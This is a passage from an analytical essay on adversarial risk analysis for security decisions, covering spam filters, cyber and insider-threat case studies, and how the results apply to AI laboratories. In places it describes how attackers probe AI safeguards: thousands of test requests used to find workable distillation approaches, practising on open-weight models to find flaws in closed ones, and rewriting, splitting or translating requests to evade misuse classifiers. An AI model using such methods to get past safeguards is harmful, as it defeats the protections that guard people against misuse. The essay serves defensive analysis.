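|---|---|---|
| Novice who needs weeks of help | Good fit if he has no similar tool | Poor fit, since he is unlikely to know how fast the developer finds and repairs flaws |
| Platform that resells access | Poor fit, because it sends refused requests elsewhere | Partial fit, because it profits from continued access but can switch |
| Company distilling the model | Poor fit, because it wants many answers rather than one finished project | Good fit |
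| State-backed specialist | Poor fit, because he has skills and may persist for years | Poor fit if he keeps what he builds |

AI may also be reducing the effort that attacks require. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it when they had. Defenders used to create more work for such a group every time they learned to recognise one of its tools. In the discovery-and-repair game, if the attacker's cost of effort falls to a quarter of its previous level, the product of the two rates has to be four times as high to deter him.

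### Attackers who test a safeguard

An attacker can also learn about a safeguard by testing it. Anthropic reports that a laboratory that wanted to distil Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests to find out which approaches would work. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The uplift model does not include such testing, because its attacker makes only the requests that his project needs.

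Suppose a campaign costs an attacker 40 and gains him 100 if it gets past the safeguards, and he thinks it has a 0.3 probability of doing so. He expects to lose 10, so he doesn't attack. Now suppose a test costing 5 would tell him whether the campaign will work. He runs the test, attacks only if it shows that the campaign will succeed, and expects to gain 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13. The developer, who thought she had deterred him, now faces a 30% chance of a campaign that is certain to succeed.

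She can make the test less useful by repairing what it reveals before the campaign starts. If she does so with probability ρ, his expected gain from testing falls to

0.3 × [(1 − ρ) × 100 − 40] − 5

which is negative once ρ is above about 43%. He then has no reason to run the test, provided he knows how fast she makes repairs. This is a further benefit of quick repair, and one that the discovery-and-repair game leaves out because its attacker already knows everything he needs.

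An attacker's tests also give the developer information, since thousands of unusual requests are evidence of what he wants and how he works. But she has to notice them, and he can avoid that by practising on another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The closed model's developer doesn't see those tests, so she can fix a weakness before an attacker uses it only if her own testers find it.

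## Is there evidence that modelling the attacker leads to better decisions?

The best evidence for ARA would come from comparing the losses of similar defenders who chose their defences by different methods. Studies that compare ARA with an alternative mostly use simulated attackers, often generated by the same model that the defender uses. Such a test can show that ARA works when its assumptions about the attacker are right, but not how often they are right.

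### Real attackers and human volunteers

Field evidence could come from the security games that agencies use to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues credit these systems with savings, but the savings don't show that modelling the attacker improves decisions, because an agency can save money just by scheduling its staff better. Since the systems use games, even a clear success would support modelling the attacker in general, not ARA in particular.

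A proper field test is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose attackers succeed at 10% of sites a year under the old patrols and 5% under the new ones. Researchers would have to follow more than 400 sites for a year under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In an experiment, researchers can collect as many attacks from volunteers as they need. The 2025 experiment described earlier supports the assumption that attackers weigh their chances, but expected utility and quantal response models both make that assumption. To distinguish between the models, an experimenter could offer two targets worth 10 and 8 to the attacker, then raise the value of the second to 9. An attacker who maximises expected utility always chooses the first target. In a quantal response model with λ = 0.5, he chooses it 73% of the time before the change and 62% after it. A level-k attacker's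 choice depends on where he expects the guard to be, so the experimenter would also have to vary what the attacker knows about the defender's habits.

A model that predicts volunteers' choices well may still not help a defender who has to supply its inputs herself. In Green's tests, game theorists predicted decisions in real conflicts no better than students did.

### A spam filter that expects altered messages

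Spam filtering suits a test of ARA because the defender makes thousands of decisions and can check each one. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each contained. They trained a filter on three quarters of the emails and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. Before each test, a simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message to make it look legitimate.

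An ordinary filter compares how common a message is in spam and in honest mail. The ARA filter also allows for the messages that a spammer may have started from. If all mistakes are equally bad, it labels a message x′ as spam when

P(spam) × Σ p(x → x′) × P(x | spam) > P(honest) × P(x′ | honest)

The sum runs over every original message x that could have become x′. The term p(x → x′) is the attack forecast, the probability that a spammer with message x would turn it into x′. The filter estimates it by simulating spammers with different gains, costs and beliefs.

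The table gives the results, with a baseline for unaltered mail from Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

| Filter | Accuracy | Spam missed | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered mail | 88.6% | 19% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary, altered spam | 76.1% | 50% | 6.8% |
| ARA, altered spam | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(Both papers print the 6.8% as 0.680, but only 0.068 fits the accuracy they give.)

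The ARA filter did better on altered spam than the ordinary filter did on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked less legitimate mail. The simulated spammer loses little by adding a word, so the filter's model gives a very low probability to spam arriving unaltered. The filter therefore treats a message that looks like unaltered spam as probably legitimate and lets it through. Spam from someone who never added a word might get through in the same way, but the test didn't include such a spammer.

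The test spammer closely matched the filter's model of him, because his gains, cost per added word and taste for risk were the averages of the distributions in that model. Naveiro and colleagues describe him as a worst case because he also knew how likely the filter was to catch each message.

They then gave the spammer mistaken beliefs about his chances of being caught, and added a third filter based on game theory, which treats the defender's assumptions about those beliefs as certain. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the ARA and game-theoretic filters did about equally well, and an ARA filter that allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. When his beliefs were further from the assumed ones, the ARA filter did better than the game-theoretic one, and its accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting. This test is better evidence than the first because the attacker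 could differ from what the defender expected, though only in his beliefs about being caught.

The advantage over the ordinary filter also held on other data. When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of the ARA filter scored 90% on the same emails, compared with 72% for the ordinary filter. On two other collections, the scores were 82% compared with 53% and 96% compared with 80%, and the ordinary filter missed every spam message in both. The comparison did not include the simpler remedy of repeatedly retraining the ordinary filter on the spam that gets past it.

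Rios Insua and colleagues argue for extending this approach to machine learning more widely. To show how fragile an undefended system can be, they use a network that reads handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 62% after changes to the images so small that a person would still read the digits correctly. Most research on defending such systems uses game theory and assumes that each side knows the other's aims, an assumption they consider unrealistic in security. They also note that the attack on the digit reader requires exact knowledge of the network's weights, and that attackers outside the organisation that runs a system almost never have perfect knowledge of it. Open-weight models are an exception.

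### An opponent who may not exist

The convoy study, *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, tested how much a defender gains by modelling an opponent, and how much she loses by doing so when there is no opponent. The defender is a traveller on a grid of 36 junctions. Each road she takes reduces her score, and each junction adds a payoff the first time she reaches it. At each turn, an opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%. One type of opponent cuts the best payoff. The other expects her to avoid that junction and cuts the second best.

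The researchers generated 100 networks and ran every combination of four factors on each, 5,400 runs in all:

- the opponent (none, or either of the two types)
- the traveller's strategy (allow for an opponent or ignore him)
- her beliefs about average payoffs (accurate, 10% too high or 10% too low)
- her method of searching for a route (three versions).

An analysis of variance divided the variation in her reward among the factors and their combinations. Her average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent raised her reward by about 5 points when there was one and lowered it by about 5 when there was none.

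On these figures, she should model an opponent only if she thinks he is more likely than not to exist. She might avoid much of the loss by including "no opponent" as a third type, but her model in the study had only the other two. The test opponents were also all of those two types, so she never faced one who reasoned in a way she hadn't considered.

The effect is statistically clear but small. Based on the printed sums of squares, the presence and type of opponent account for about 66% of the variation in reward, her search method for about 2%, and the match between the opponent and her strategy for less than 1%. The study compares ARA only with ignoring the opponent, not with game theory.

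### Testing a Nash solution

Ekin and colleagues compared ARA with a game-theoretic solution in the cybersecurity example described earlier. The ARA choice, level 9, was best against 42% of the varied attackers, while the game-theoretic choice, level 8, was best against 25%.

These percentages depend on the range from which the researchers drew the attackers' fondness for risk. They used the same range as the ARA model. With average success probabilities, attackers who would attack at level 8 but not at level 9 make up about 42% of that range.

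The choice of level 9 is more robust than the percentages. On the paper's figures, level 9 is better than level 8 if nobody attacks at level 9 and the probability of an attack at level 8 is above about 3%. Level 9 was also still recommended when the researchers made the company much less certain of the attacker's beliefs about his chances. But a manager who calculated the 3% figure would have had good reason to buy level 9 without simulating any attackers.

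### Defences for a small company

Case studies show what ARA recommends, but they contain no attacks that could test the recommendations. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) advised a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers, whose data they simplified and disguised. The company faced the risk of fires, computer viruses and a competitor knocking its website offline by flooding it with traffic. It could choose from 40 combinations of security measures and from four insurance options.

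For fires, the researchers used five years of local fire brigade records. They had no such records for the competitor, so they simulated his decision 1,000 times for each level of protection against floods of traffic. The table gives capacity in gigabits per second.

| Capacity of the protection | Price | Attempts forecast in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 18 to 30 |
| 2 | €2,400 | 18 to 30 |
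| 5 | €3,600 | 12 to 30 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 1 to 30, with an average of 21 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | 0 |

The best plan combined the largest protection system, a firewall, an anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance. Its expected utility was 0.9954, compared with 0.9950 and 0.9949 for the second and third best plans and 0.8242 for the worst. Dropping the anti-fire system would therefore have barely reduced the company's expected utility, and would have brought the total price under €15,000.

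The model of the competitor matters because the best choice of protection depends on how many attempts the company expects. A successful attempt takes the website down for four hours on average and costs the company about €40,000 in market share. About 3% of attempts would overwhelm the protection with a capacity of 10, so each attempt against it costs the company about €1,200 on average. The largest system costs €7,200 more, so it is worthwhile if the company expects more than about six attempts a year.

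The ARA forecast of 21 attempts is well above six, but the competitor would lose money on them on average. Each attempt costs him €792 and gains him an average of about €1,200 in market share. He also has a 0.2% chance of being caught, which would cost him about €2.4 million, or an average of €4,900 per attempt. He attacks anyway because the model assumes that he is strongly attracted to risk. If he cared only about average profit, he would not attack once the capacity reached 10, and the company could save €7,200.

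Rios Insua and colleagues recommend varying the assumptions to see whether the best plan changes, especially since the leading plans are so close, but they did not do this. They also did not compare the best plan with one from another method.

### An insider who prefers to fail

*Insider threat modeling* compares a decision made with ARA to one made without it, and the two differ. An organisation worried about a malicious employee can buy software that detects unusual behaviour, train its staff or carry out random audits. The employee then chooses a small, medium or large attack. The researchers first wrote down attack probabilities directly, as an organisation might by intuition, and then derived new ones by simulating the employee's decision. All the figures are illustrative.

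| Defence | Large attack, by intuition | Large attack, by ARA | Expected utility, by intuition | Expected utility, by ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | 5% | 84% | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Training | 20% | 31% | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | 10% | 70% | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Training is the best defence under the intuitive probabilities, but detection software is best under the ARA forecast because large attacks are the easiest to stop and trace.

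The printed figures for the employee's aims make this forecast hard to believe. He most wants the organisation to leave its defences as they are after the attack, and he expects improvements after a large success but rarely after a failure. On average, a large attack that fails and gets him caught is worth about 82 to him, while one that succeeds unnoticed is worth about −56. When the organisation has detection software, he picks a large attack because it is the most likely to fail.

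The example therefore shows that ARA can change a decision, but not that the new decision is better. Because the forecast is broken into parts, a reader can trace the 84% back to an implausible motive, which they could not do with a single number from an expert. But the researchers specified dozens of distributions to get the 84%, and an organisation that looked only at the final forecast would see nothing wrong with it.

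The paper's second model adds workplace culture, since employees who feel watched may cooperate less, and allows for attacks that the organisation blocks in advance. Training is then the best defence whether the probabilities come from intuition or ARA. Some of the printed values for the ARA version don't follow from the inputs, but recalculating them leaves training ahead, at about −1.3 compared with −8.2 for detection software. Comparing intuition with ARA alone therefore understates how much the decision in this example depends on whether the model includes culture.

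### Screening shipping containers

*Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* (Merrick and McLay, 2010) adds deterrence, among other changes, to an earlier analysis of American ports. It starts with a model in which the probability that a container hides radioactive material is fixed at about 5 in 10 billion. Half of the threats that get through lead to a dirty bomb attack, which costs $40 billion, so the expected loss without screening is $10 per container. Screening a container costs $6 and detects 80% of real threats, but it also sets off a false alarm for 2.5% of containers, and each inspection costs $600. Under these assumptions, the best decision is not to screen.

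This analysis leaves out smugglers who avoid containers because of the screening. Merrick and McLay conclude that once they include deterrence, repeated screening and aims other than cost, the answer depends on the key inputs.

Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly when deterrence alone would change the decision. If officers inspect every container that sets off an alarm, the policy costs about $6 + 0.025 × $600 = $21 per container. Inspections find 90% of the threats that set off an alarm, so the policy stops 72% of all threats. Without any deterrence, it is worthwhile if the expected loss from attacks exceeds about $21 / 0.72 = $29 per container, and if it deterred every smuggler, that threshold would fall to $21. An analyst who ignores deterrence can therefore make the wrong decision only if the expected loss is between $21 and $29. The range would be narrower if deterred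 smugglers brought the material in by private boat instead.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the same kind of screening problem. They compared the methods' assumptions, required judgements, calculated risks and insights. They found that estimating the distribution of an attacker's choices is complex, especially when he adapts to the defence. ARA and related methods helped to break this task into parts, and showed explicitly how the risk shifts when the defender changes her decision. The comparison gives good grounds for choosing a method that an analyst can explain, but it doesn't show which method forecasts most accurately.

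### Which results apply to AI?

No one appears to have published an ARA of a frontier laboratory's decisions about protecting weights, releasing a model or choosing safeguards. Zhang's proposal to describe attackers before testing a model is among the closest work, but it does not include a forecast of what the attackers would do.

Zhang also describes a release decision where such a forecast would have been useful. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open-weight models from other developers did about as well. These results suggest that an attacker already had similar tools, which matters for estimating uplift. But they don't show how many people would use the new model instead of an existing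 one, or how many would attempt an attack only because the new model was available.

The spam experiments apply most directly to the classifiers that screen requests to a hosted model. In both cases the attacker alters his messages to get past a filter, and the defender makes many decisions and can learn from her mistakes. But the spammer in the experiments could add only one or two words from a known list, whereas someone trying to misuse a model can rewrite his whole request, split it into harmless-looking parts or switch to another language. The ARA filter has to consider every original message the attacker might have altered, and Naveiro and colleagues warn that the number of possible alterations doubles with each word the filter takes into account.

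The results on choosing defences apply less directly to protecting weights. A laboratory could use the structure of the Spanish case study to compare security measures, with weight theft in place of the flood of traffic. It couldn't carry over the conclusion that a large enough system stops all attacks, because that depended on one competitor with a known price for each attempt. Laboratories could also use the structure of the insider example, since they too have to weigh monitoring their staff against keeping their trust, but they would have to estimate the probabilities from their own employees and incidents.

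In the convoy result, the traveller lost about as much by preparing for an imaginary opponent as she gained by preparing for a real one. A laboratory that plans for a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to face such evenly balanced losses. If it would lose a hundred times as much from a theft as from unnecessary security, planning for a thief is worthwhile even if one is quite unlikely to exist.

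Too few thefts of model weights are publicly known to test these forecasts. A laboratory could test parts of a forecast, such as whether a red team picks the predicted route, but it could not test whether a real thief would try.

AI misuse is frequent enough to test ARA properly. Before introducing an identity check, a company could write down two forecasts, one from ARA and one that assumes attack rates stay the same. It could then apply the check to a random half of the accounts it suspects and see which forecast was closer. The main difficulty is that an attacker who moves to a competitor's model looks the same in the company's records as one who has given up. Companies would have to compare records to tell the two apart, and even then they would miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model on their own computer.
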